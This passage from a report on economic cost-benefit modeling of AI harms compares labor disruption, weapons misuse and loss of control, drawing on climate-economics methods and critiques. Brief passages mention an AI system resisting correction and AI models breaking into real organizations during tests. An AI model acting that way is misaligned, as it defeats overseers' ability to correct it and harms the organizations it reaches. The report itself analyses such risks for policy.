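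Millner cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky showing that if utility has a limit, events of sufficiently low probability cannot change the ranking of any two policies. How low the probability must be depends on the limit and the policies. If the limit is very high, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance might still change the choice.

A government could also ignore every probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million. Weitzman calls such cutoffs arbitrary, and they are easy to abuse. If 100 laboratories each ran a separate one-in-2-million risk of causing a catastrophe, a regulator assessing them one by one would ignore them all, although together they would pose a risk of about one in 20,000.

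A better reply is that at one in 10^20, nobody can tell whether a safety measure makes extinction more or less likely, so the vast loss could count equally well for or against it. This gives a modeler a reason to leave out such probabilities but not all small ones. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work pays for itself if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. A $1 million project within that program would need to reduce that chance by only 1.5 in a billion. No one could measure an effect that small, but a government can reasonably fund the project if it has evidence that the program as a whole works.

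## Adding the harms together

The illustrative comparison below uses invented inputs to combine the costs of labor disruption, weapons misuse and loss of control over ten years. It uses an η of 2 and no discounting, and it values a life at 180 years of average consumption, the ratio Jones used for the United States. Costs are in years of average consumption per person, so a cost of 0.1 is about as bad as everyone giving up 1% of their consumption for ten years.

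### Three harms on one scale

| Harm | What happens within ten years | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor disruption | 5% of people lose 20% of their income for the whole period | 0.05 × (1/0.8 − 1) × 10 | 0.125 |
| Weapons misuse | A 10% chance that 0.1% of people die | 0.10 × 0.001 × 180 | 0.018 |
| Loss of control | A 1% chance that everyone dies | 0.01 × 180 | 1.8 |

In the labor row, average consumption is 1, and the welfare from consuming c for a year is −1/c, the standard formula when η is 2. A worker whose income falls by 20% loses 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25 in welfare a year. The loss is more than 0.20 because each dollar matters more when the worker is poorer.

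Loss of control accounts for 93% of the total. It is equivalent to losing 22 months of everyone's consumption, compared with about six weeks for labor disruption and one week for weapons misuse. It outranks labor disruption if its probability exceeds about 0.07% (0.125/180). If a life were worth a tenth as much, as Chevalier's comparison with asteroid defense suggested, the threshold would be 0.7%.

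Whether labor disruption or loss of control ranks first depends on which group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project is right, because their forecasts fall on both sides of 0.07% a decade. The skeptics' median of 0.12%, spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, comes to about 0.016% a decade. At that rate, loss of control has a cost of 0.028, and labor disruption ranks first. The worried participants' median of 20% comes to 2.6% a decade and a cost of 4.7, almost 40 times the cost of labor disruption.

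The other two rows are also sensitive to their inputs. If the displaced workers lost half their income instead of a fifth, the harm from labor disruption would be 0.5, four times as large. Weapons misuse ranks last even though the attack in the table would kill about 8 million people worldwide. An attack ten times as deadly, with the same 10% chance, would raise its harm to 0.18, above labor disruption. Cybercrime would add only 0.007 over ten years if everyone shares the loss, because Anterola and colleagues' figure of $68 billion a year is about 0.07% of a $100 trillion world economy.

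### How a net total hides the losers

Suppose AI also raises everyone's income by 2% for the ten years. That gain is worth (1 − 1/1.02) × 10, or about 0.20, which is more than the 0.125 lost through labor disruption. A report that gave only the net effect on incomes would show a gain of about 0.07.

In that figure, 95% of people each gain the equivalent of about ten weeks' consumption. The other 5% are still 18% poorer than before, and each loses the equivalent of more than two years' consumption. The η in the formula gives their losses extra weight, but a reader can't tell from the total that anyone lost. Modelers can avoid this by reporting gains and losses separately for each group.

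People who lose from AI can also affect whether its development continues. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an economy in which AI's total gain is large enough for its owners to compensate everyone else. Ordinary households can halt development, but they permanently lose a share of their consumption if they do. They cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies, which would pay off if AI displaced them. If they are sufficiently averse to risk, they halt development despite the total gain, but they would let it continue if they could buy those assets. Real workers may have no such veto, but the model gives a reason to expect opposition to AI even when the net total looks positive.

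### When averting both disasters is a mistake

A government might use such a table to fund every policy that costs less than the harm it would prevent. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this method fails when the harms and costs are large relative to the economy.

In their simplest example there are two dates, today and a later one, and two catastrophes that will certainly happen at the later date unless society averts them. Each halves consumption. Consumption today is 1, so later consumption is 1 if society averts both, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. With η at 2 and no discounting, welfare is:

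V = −(1 / consumption today + 1 / consumption later)

If society does nothing, V is −(1 + 4) = −5. If it gives up a share w of consumption at both dates to avert one catastrophe, V is −3/(1 − w). This equals −5 when w is 40%, so 40% is society's willingness to pay, the largest share it would give up. If it averts both, V is −2/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60%. The separate figures of 40% for each catastrophe add up to 80%, but society would pay only 60% to avert both, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

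If only one of the catastrophes existed, willingness to pay to avert it would be 33%. The threat of the other raises that figure to 40%, because a further loss would hurt people more if they had already become poorer. This increase occurs only if η is above 1.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Both policies pass a separate cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%.

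| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which. Once society has averted one, it would pay at most (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% cost.

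Martin and Pindyck's general rule covers any number of catastrophes that arrive at random and may recur. It converts the willingness to pay for each, w, and the cost of averting it, τ, into changes in welfare:

b = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

k = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The government should then choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

score = (1 + sum of all b) / (product of all (1 + k))

They summarize this as "benefits add, costs multiply." One of their examples has a large catastrophe, with a willingness to pay of 50% and a cost of 33%, and two smaller ones, each with a willingness to pay of 37.5% and a cost of 20%. With η at 2, averting only the large one scores 1.33, averting all three scores 1.37, and averting only the two smaller ones scores 1.41, the best result. A government has to compare every combination, because it would miss this answer if it started with the worst catastrophe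 and worked down the list.

The usual test of benefit against cost works well for a few small policies. A $10 billion AI safety program barely changes what the United States can afford to spend on anything else, but spending 15.8% of GDP, as in Jones's baseline, would change it a great deal. Many small policies can have the same effect as one large one. If society faces many identical small catastrophes, each with a willingness to pay of 2% and a cost of 1.5%, it should avert only 17 of them when η is 2, and 6 when η is 4.

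### Seven catastrophes

*Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) applies the rule to seven real dangers. It adds up what society would pay to avert each one if the other six did not exist. All percentages below are permanent shares of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Willingness to pay if alone, η = 2 | With the other six, η = 2 | Avert? | With the other six, η = 4 | Avert? |
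|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 12.5% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 3.3% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 6.3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 3.2% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 4.3% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 0.8% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

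For each of the seven harms, society's willingness to pay to avert it while the other six remain exceeds the cost at both values of η. Even so, society should not avert all seven at either value. With η at 2, society would pay 34% of consumption to avert all seven, while the amounts it would pay to avert each one separately add up to 46%.

As η, the measure of risk aversion, rises, climate change replaces bioterrorism among the catastrophes worth preventing. In these estimates, a bioterrorist attack happens every 25 years on average and does moderate damage, while a climate catastrophe happens every 250 years and cuts consumption by about 20%. A more risk-averse society cares more about the rare, severe event. Once it has given up 4% of consumption to prevent a climate catastrophe, preventing bioterrorism is no longer worth the cost. Similarly, a government that became more cautious about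 loss of control of AI might rationally spend less on preventing its misuse for weapons.

Martin and Pindyck call these numbers rough. The data on floods, storms and earthquakes are fairly good, but the terrorism figures come from a few people's judgment.

The value placed on a life can also change which catastrophes are worth averting. In 2017 they compared a virus that kills 5% of people on average with nuclear terrorism that mainly destroys income. Averting either one would cost 5% of consumption. If a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, it is best to avert both. If a life is worth only three times lifetime consumption and η is 4, it is best to avert only nuclear terrorism.

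Few AI policies would eliminate a danger completely, but the rule also applies to policies that only reduce its likelihood. Society would pay more than half as much to halve the likelihood of a catastrophe as to eliminate the risk.

### When one AI harm affects another

Martin and Pindyck assume that catastrophes strike independently. That is reasonable for earthquakes and viruses, but AI harms could easily have the same cause. For example, a developer afraid of falling behind may weaken its safeguards against misuse, cut short its safety tests and rush out products that replace workers.

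In the model of an AI race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster harms both rivals, whoever causes it. A planner who cared about both would deploy an advanced system only if its value, V, exceeded:

V = [I + 2 × (1 − π) × D] / π

I is the cost of deploying the system, π is the chance that it causes no disaster, and D is the loss to each side if it does cause one. With invented values of 1 for I, 90% for π and 20 for D, the planner would require a value of 5.6. A developer that ignored its rival's loss would count D once instead of twice and require only 3.3. The model also implies that developers who worry most about a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest reason to race.

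In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace AI's social, environmental and existential risks to a deeper shared cause, an economy organized around growth. They argue that building advanced AI in such an economy raises all three kinds of risk together. Their remedies include capping resource use and favoring AI tools over autonomous agents. This supports modeling the harms together, but a modeler would still need to estimate how much each harm would fall if growth slowed.

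A shared cause changes the total expected harm even if the probability of each harm stays the same. Suppose two harms each have a 10% chance of halving consumption. With η at 2, the expected welfare loss is 0.21 if they are independent and 0.30 if they always happen together, because the second halving comes when people are already poorer. For extinction, a shared cause lowers the combined risk. Two independent 10% risks combine to 19%, but if a single failure would cause both, the combined risk is 10%.

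One harm can also lead to another. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner describe how the same process that takes clerks' jobs could also take control away from people. In their account, companies hand decisions to AI to cut costs, and competitors have to follow. Eventually human managers become the slowest part of the economy, and the pressure to replace them is hard to resist.

Such links could matter more than the harms themselves. In the ten-year comparison, weapons misuse accounts for a loss of 0.018. If a large attack led governments to hurriedly put AI in charge of their defenses, and this raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the link would add 0.10 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.18, ten times the loss from the attack's own deaths. If mass layoffs raised the risk by just 0.1 percentage points, perhaps by weakening governments' ability to regulate, that would also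 add 0.18, more than the 0.125 lost from the layoffs themselves. Nobody has measured either effect, and a modeler who leaves them out is assuming they are zero.

Linked harms are also easy to count twice. When Anthropic's models broke into real organizations during tests, no person had intended an attack, so the break-ins belong under loss of control. But a victim's insurance claim would look like any other cybercrime loss, so a modeler who used insurance data to estimate harm from weapons misuse might count it there too.

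When one policy would prevent several harms, Martin and Pindyck treat those harms as a single catastrophe, with a combined frequency and a mixture of their damages. In their table, separate programs against nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism each cost 3% of consumption. A single 3% program that stopped both would bring the same benefits at half the cost.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a licensing system for powerful models costs 1% of consumption for ten years, or about 0.101. It reduces the harm from loss of control by 4% (a benefit of 0.072), from weapons misuse by half (0.009) and from labor disruption by a fifth (0.025). No single benefit would justify the system, but together they come to 0.106, slightly more than the cost. If licensing also delayed the 2% rise in incomes by a year, the cost would increase by 0.02 and exceed the benefits. Whether licensing is worthwhile therefore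 depends on every harm it affects and on the benefits it delays.

### How much extinction risk the benefits could justify

In the ten-year comparison, higher incomes could never justify a large risk of extinction. With η at 2, even infinite consumption for everyone would be worth only 10 years of average consumption, and a 5.6% chance of extinction would cancel that gain. Jones (2024) studies this trade-off over a longer period in *The AI Dilemma*. The working-paper version adds that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten extinction. A modeler therefore shouldn't combine the growth expected from very powerful AI with the risk from less powerful AI.

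Jones compares a world without AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, with one where AI speeds up growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. With η at 2, his welfare formula reduces to:

welfare = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Here m is the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate, and 0.01 is the discount rate after allowing for births. Without AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Society should accept the gamble if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Faster growth only shrinks the second term, so welfare cannot exceed 350 even with infinite consumption.

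A lower death rate raises the first term, which has no such ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate to 0.5%, welfare rises to 458, and the acceptable risk is 29%.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

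When η is 2 or 3, the promise of longer lives matters far more than the promise of wealth. But halving the death rate in this model means doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is a lot to expect. Less dangerous AI systems built only for medical research might produce some of the same cures. If so, only the extra years of life from the riskier AI should count in favor of the gamble.

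Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. With infinite consumption, η at 2 and almost no discounting, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, partly because the birth rate stays constant in the model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and Jones finds that a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%. Someone who doesn't think that adding people makes the world better would reject much of this reasoning.

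*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024), a post written for effective altruists, changes two of Jones's assumptions. In Jones's simpler model, where society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI, growth stops when the AI does. Houlden lets the economy keep growing by 2% a year without the AI, so society gives up less growth by stopping. The optimal running time falls from 37 years to 15 in the most affected case, but changes only modestly in most others.

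Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety work that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. The gain can reach 3.3% of the value of the whole future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. Houlden later found an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases that the original results missed.

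### Why two models disagree so much

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. With a 3% discount rate and AI that would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% when η is 1.5, their preferred value. When η is 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

Most of the gap comes from how the two papers value life. Jones values a year of life at six years of average consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive and give that minimum a welfare of zero. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which is implausible, though 47,000 would be a plausible income in dollars. With η at 2, that multiple makes one year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. The last column below shows Growiec and Prettner's limits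 recalculated with Jones's value of six.

| η | Highest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Their finding that society should reject almost any extinction risk therefore depends on a value of life far above what people's choices suggest. Their estimates of willingness to pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction change less under Jones's value of life, because they use an η of 1, which implies a value closer to Jones's. With the same growth and discount rates, willingness to pay falls only from 87.5% of consumption to 80%.

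Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear later. An AI system might start with the right goals but resist correction when circumstances change, or the side effects of rapid growth might build up. When the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, they find that society should never accept the gamble if η is 1.5 or higher. That result also uses their very high value of life. But if growth itself creates the danger, a modeler can't estimate AI's benefits and risks separately and subtract one from the other.

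Lashkari raises an objection that points toward accepting more risk. Studies find that when income rises by 1%, the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's model, that implies an η of about 0.3 to 0.8. When η is 1 or below, the value of extra consumption has no upper limit, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. But the conflict with the studies is a reason to doubt that one number can describe both how people value safety as they grow richer and how much risk to everyone's survival they should accept.

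Jones's method also treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 1% of people. In the ten-year comparison, both count as a loss of 1.8. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this view: a population can recover from individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction. If extinction counted as twice as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths, loss of control would outrank labor disruption once its probability exceeded about 0.035%, instead of 0.07%.

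## How much precision the totals can claim

The three costs in the ten-year comparison add up to 1.943 years of average consumption per person, but nobody knows the inputs well enough to justify four digits. Critics have said for years that climate models have the same false precision, and climate estimates have since changed a great deal.

### Pindyck's case against climate models

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called integrated assessment models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis." He had three main reasons.

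Modelers have to choose inputs that no evidence can settle, and those choices largely determine the result. Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at about $11 a tonne in 2011, while Stern's 2007 review implied more than $200. Pindyck says that Nordhaus would have reached a conclusion similar to Stern's if he had used Stern's inputs, and vice versa. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015), he adds that once people agree on a discount rate, they hardly need a model. Since economists defend rates from about 1% to 5%, a modeler who already favors strict or lax policy can pick a rate that supports it.

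Pindyck argues that damage functions are based on neither theory nor data. Modelers choose coefficients so that a few degrees of warming reduces output by a few percent, because that is the common view. Nordhaus, for example, cited an IPCC estimate that 4 °C of warming would reduce output by 1% to 5%, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models. Studies of weather use real data, but they cover small changes over short periods. Economists don't know whether warming lowers the level of output, as in DICE, or its growth rate, which Pindyck thinks is more likely. A 1% cut in the level stays at 1%, but a cut in growth from 2% to 1.9% a year leaves output about 9% lower after a century.

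Pindyck's last reason concerns catastrophes. He rejects Weitzman's dismal theorem but agrees that the chance of an enormous loss is the main argument for strict policy. A curve fitted to 2 °C or 3 °C of warming can't be used to estimate such a loss, and he calls it meaningless to put 5 °C or 7 °C into the equation.

### Why random sampling does not fill the gap

Pindyck objects that Monte Carlo simulation, which draws inputs at random, covers only the uncertainty a modeler has thought to put into the equations. For example, the DICE-2023 damage curve rises with the square of temperature, but a hypothetical curve that rises with the cube can fit the same estimate at 3 °C.

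| Warming | Output lost, squared curve | Output lost, cubed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 25.0% |

If a modeler keeps the squared curve and varies its coefficient by up to half in either direction, losses at 6 °C range from 6% to 19%. Even a million draws of the coefficient would never produce the 25% loss that the cubed curve gives.

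The choice of probability distribution matters too. Pindyck compared three distributions for future warming with the same average and variance, and they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

The same problem arises with AI. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the structure of the calculation, and sampling different values for Carlsmith's six probabilities doesn't change that structure. No number of samples would produce Soares's version of the argument, in which several things must all go right for people to survive.

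### Pindyck's alternative

Pindyck would ask experts directly about catastrophes, much as Cold War analysts had to judge the chance and effects of a nuclear exchange. In his example, climate change has a 20% chance of reducing output by 10% in fifty years, a 10% chance of reducing it by 30% and a 5% chance of reducing it by 50%. The expected loss is 7.5% of output. An analyst then gets a rough social cost of carbon by dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions that would have to be prevented.

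To complete the example with invented figures, suppose the world will produce $250 trillion a year by then, the cut will last ten years, and avoiding it means emitting a trillion tonnes less. The expected loss is $187.5 trillion. Discounting that for fifty years at 3% and dividing by the trillion tonnes gives $43 a tonne.

This calculation has the advantage that anyone can follow and redo it. But at a discount rate of 1.5% the result is $89, so his own first criticism also applies to this method, as he partly concedes by suggesting a range of rates. He also expected experts to agree more easily on the catastrophes than on the details of a model. That seems doubtful for AI, since months of debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament barely changed participants' estimates of the risk of extinction.

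### How far the carbon estimates have moved

The evidence partly supports Pindyck on the discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* traces the steps from an older version of DICE, which gave $44 a tonne, to the GIVE model, which gave $185. Newer climate equations and projections, with a 3% discount rate, raised the figure to $59. Newer damage functions raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate to 2% added the remaining $105 of the $141 increase.

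But evidence about damage can matter just as much. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2026) estimate that 1 °C of warming cuts world output by more than 20% in the long run. The DICE-2023 curve puts the loss from warming rising from 1 °C to 2 °C at about 1%. Earlier studies mostly used temperature changes within each country, while Bilal and Känzig used changes in the global average, which they found to be much more closely linked to extreme weather.

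In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) started from 1,823 published estimates and used a statistical model to give more weight to the assumptions that experts consider appropriate.

| Source | Social cost of carbon, per tonne | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| US government, 2010 | $21 | – |
| US government, 2013 | $33 | – |
| *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* | $185 | $44 to $413 |
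| DICE-2023, current policy | $66 | – |
| Moore and colleagues | $283 | $32 to $874 |
| Bilal and Känzig | over $1,200 | – |

The figures use dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the spread. The newest estimate is at least 18 times the one from DICE-2023. In a working-paper version, Moore and colleagues also report a median of $185. The mean is about $100 higher because a minority of very high values pulls it up.

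Estimates from a single study also change. In a conference discussion also titled *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Lazarus (2024) gave Bilal and Känzig's social cost of carbon as $1,056. By November 2024, Bilal and Känzig had raised it to $1,367, with a loss of 12% of output per degree. Their published loss per degree is far higher, but their social cost of carbon is still similar. The EDHEC Climate Institute places their results at the upper end of current damage estimates.

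### Errors that cancel

Climate science is the firmest part of these models, but even there the choice of settings affects the results. In *The climate in climate economics*, Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022) adjusted the climate equations of DICE-2016 to match large physical models of the climate. They used three versions of the carbon cycle and three of the temperature response, chosen to span what climate scientists consider plausible. When damages were assumed to rise with the square of warming, the social cost of carbon varied by a factor of four across these versions.

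They also found two mistakes in DICE-2016. It left too much carbon dioxide in the air, and its temperature responded too slowly. With no new climate policy, the mistakes partly canceled out and the projected warming looked plausible. Under the model's best policy, the mistakes didn't cancel out, and the model predicted more warming than any of the corrected versions.

A modeler who checked only the social cost of carbon, the usual total, would have missed both mistakes, because the average corrected version gives a similar value. DICE-2016 was also too sensitive to the discount rate, so Pindyck's claim that the rate determines nearly everything may partly reflect a fault in the models of the time.

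### One country's data

The data can also be wrong. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in *Nature* that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years. They also estimated a 62% loss of output for 2100. Critics quoted by Retraction Watch (2025) said this was roughly three times larger than similar earlier estimates.

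Much of the difference came from Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the country's data for 1995 to 1999 used the wrong kind of exchange rate, which created a false jump in output in 2000. When critics removed Uzbekistan, the results came into line with earlier work. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, also found that neighboring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so they provide less independent evidence than the study had assumed.

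A revised version of the paper lowered the estimated income loss only from 19% to 17%, but widened its likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* retracted the original in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still omits links between distant regions with connected economies. By then, the NGFS (2025), a network of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, had built the estimate into its long-term climate scenarios and had to warn users.

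### The case for building models anyway

Critics could find the Uzbekistan error because they could rerun the calculation without that country. If the 19% had been an expert's estimate, they would have had nothing to rerun. Being able to check results this way is the best argument for explicit models, and it counts against Pindyck's alternative, which depends on experts' judgment.

Pindyck replies that few people read the equations and many trust a result because a computer produced it. His example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study that predicted economic decline as resources ran out. He says its computer models made a weak argument look scientific but added little else. His warning applies most to large models. DICE is small enough for a patient reader to check, which is a good reason to keep an AI version small.

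Governments also need some number to set a tax or a budget. Pindyck himself saw a case for starting with a carbon tax at the government's estimate of $21 or $33 and changing it as people learned more.

His charge that modelers invent their damage functions is weaker than it was in 2013. GIVE uses separate studies of deaths, farming, energy use and sea level. Replacing these with either of two curves fitted to the wider literature changes the average result by only −18% or +11%. This agreement is reassuring, but studies that use similar methods can share a mistake, and Bilal and Känzig think most earlier work did. More data has improved the estimates, but they have not converged.

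Newer methods also build uncertainty into the model itself. Cai explains that an ordinary Monte Carlo study solves the model again for each draw, as though the decision-maker already knew the true inputs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard costs $3 billion and prevents a $20 billion loss that has a 20% chance of happening. The best choice in 80% of the runs is not to buy it, but someone who must decide beforehand should buy it, because the expected loss of $4 billion exceeds the safeguard's price. Jones's simulations of AI safety spending solve for the best amount in each run, so the 8.1% average is not necessarily the best choice for a government that doesn't know the true inputs.

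Models in which the decision is made beforehand can also produce results that a fixed path cannot. In work by Cai and colleagues, the social cost of carbon is high while a tipping point can still be avoided and drops as soon as it happens, because there is nothing left to prevent. The value of safety work would similarly be high before an irreversible loss of control and drop after it. But these methods still need equations and probabilities, so they address Pindyck's complaint about sampling better than his complaint about ignorance.

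### Whether the framework itself is wrong

Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argue in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2022) that better inputs would not fix these models. In their view, the standard framework plays down extreme risks and treats emissions as almost the only flaw in an economy that otherwise works well. Real economies have other flaws, such as too little investment in research, and clean technology gets cheaper as people use it. Strong policy could therefore cost much less than the models assume. They would rather set a limit on warming based on the dangers, then look for the best way to stay within it.

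The argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because AI could change the economy more than any climate policy would. A government could set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. But someone would still have to choose the limit, as with Gan's cap on lost services. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because no instrument measures the chance of losing control of AI in the way that thermometers can show whether the world has passed 2 °C.

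### Which AI inputs are measured

The inputs to an integrated assessment model of AI harm differ widely in quality. Some are measured, some are extrapolated from measurements to untested conditions, and the rest come from expert elicitation or a modeler's guess.

| Input | Basis | Values in use | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost per laid-off worker | Measured after past layoffs | 1.4 to 2.8 years | 2 |
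| Value of a life, in lifetimes of consumption | Measured for small risks | 3 to 10 | 3 |
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | Surveys and spending data, scaled up to the world | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 10 |
| Training compute needed to automate all work | Extrapolated from brains and evolution | 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP | 100 million |
| Fall in extinction risk when safety spending rises by 1% | Guessed or assumed | 0.01% to 0.275% | 28 |
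| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Elicited | 0.12% to 20% | 170 |
| Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic | Elicited | 0.005% to 1% | 200 |

These ranges are not strictly comparable. For instance, the epidemic range covers only the middle half of one panel's estimates. Even so, the two elicited probabilities vary far more than the whole social cost of carbon in Moore and colleagues' synthesis, where the top of the range is 27 times the bottom.

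Measured inputs often become extrapolations when a modeler uses them, as when the layoff studies are used to estimate the effects of job losses caused by AI. Test results can also be less certain than they look. Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 simulated network attacks are consistent with a true success rate from 26% to 88%. Its success rate against real companies is even less certain, because they have staff who respond to an attack. The table has no row for the links between harms because nobody has estimated them.

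Measuring the labor loss better would therefore do little to make the total more precise. In the ten-year comparison, the total is 0.17 years of consumption with the skeptics' estimate of extinction risk and 4.8 with the worried participants'. Even if economists measured the labor loss perfectly, the second figure would still be 28 times the first. Better measurement would still be useful for deciding how to help displaced workers, which is a good reason to report the labor loss separately.

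### How to report the results

A modeler can limit false precision by showing a separate result for each value of a disputed assumption. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* does this for the discount rate, reporting $80 at 3%, $118 at 2.5%, $185 at 2% and $308 at 1.5%, each with its own range. A single range covering all four would hide how much of the spread comes from the discount rate. For AI, a modeler could vary two disputed inputs together. The table below does this with the costs from the ten-year comparison, in years of average consumption per person.

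| | Skeptics' risk, standard value of life | Skeptics' risk, a tenth of that value | Worried participants' risk, standard value of life | Worried participants' risk, a tenth of that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor disruption | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Weapons misuse | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Loss of control | 0.028 | 0.003 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.13 | 4.8 | 0.59 |

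Cutting the value of life to a tenth changes the total but not which harm ranks first. Labor disruption ranks first in both of the skeptics' columns, and loss of control ranks first in both of the worried participants' columns. Officials who only want to know which harm is largest could therefore stop arguing about the value of life and focus on the probability. An average of the four totals, about 1.4, would hide this pattern.

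Elicited probabilities should come with a break-even value, the probability at which the decision changes. Loss of control outranks labor disruption if its probability is above about 0.07% a decade, and a reader can judge whether it is without settling on an exact figure. The weapons misuse attack in the comparison kills 0.1% of people and would outrank labor disruption only if its probability exceeded 69% a decade. For an attack ten times as deadly, the break-even probability would be only 7%. The severity of the worst plausible attack therefore deserves more study than the exact probability of the smaller one.

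Every total should appear with its parts. GIVE's $185 consists of $90 for deaths from heat and cold, $84 for farming, $9 for energy and $2 for sea-level rise. The farming figure could be anywhere from −$23 to $263, and the breakdown lets a reader who distrusts it still use the rest. An AI report should also label each part's inputs as measured, extrapolated or elicited, so that readers can see that a wage loss from payroll records is more certain than a forecast of extinction.

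These rules still let the modeler choose which assumptions to vary and how far, and a biased modeler could vary only those that barely change the totals. A government could limit that choice by asking skeptics and worried experts to write down their inputs before anyone runs the model, then publishing both sets of results.

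## Comparing harms by severity ratings instead of a single total

Officials who distrust any total could instead ask experts to rate every harm on the same severity scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk this way.

### How the experts rated 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

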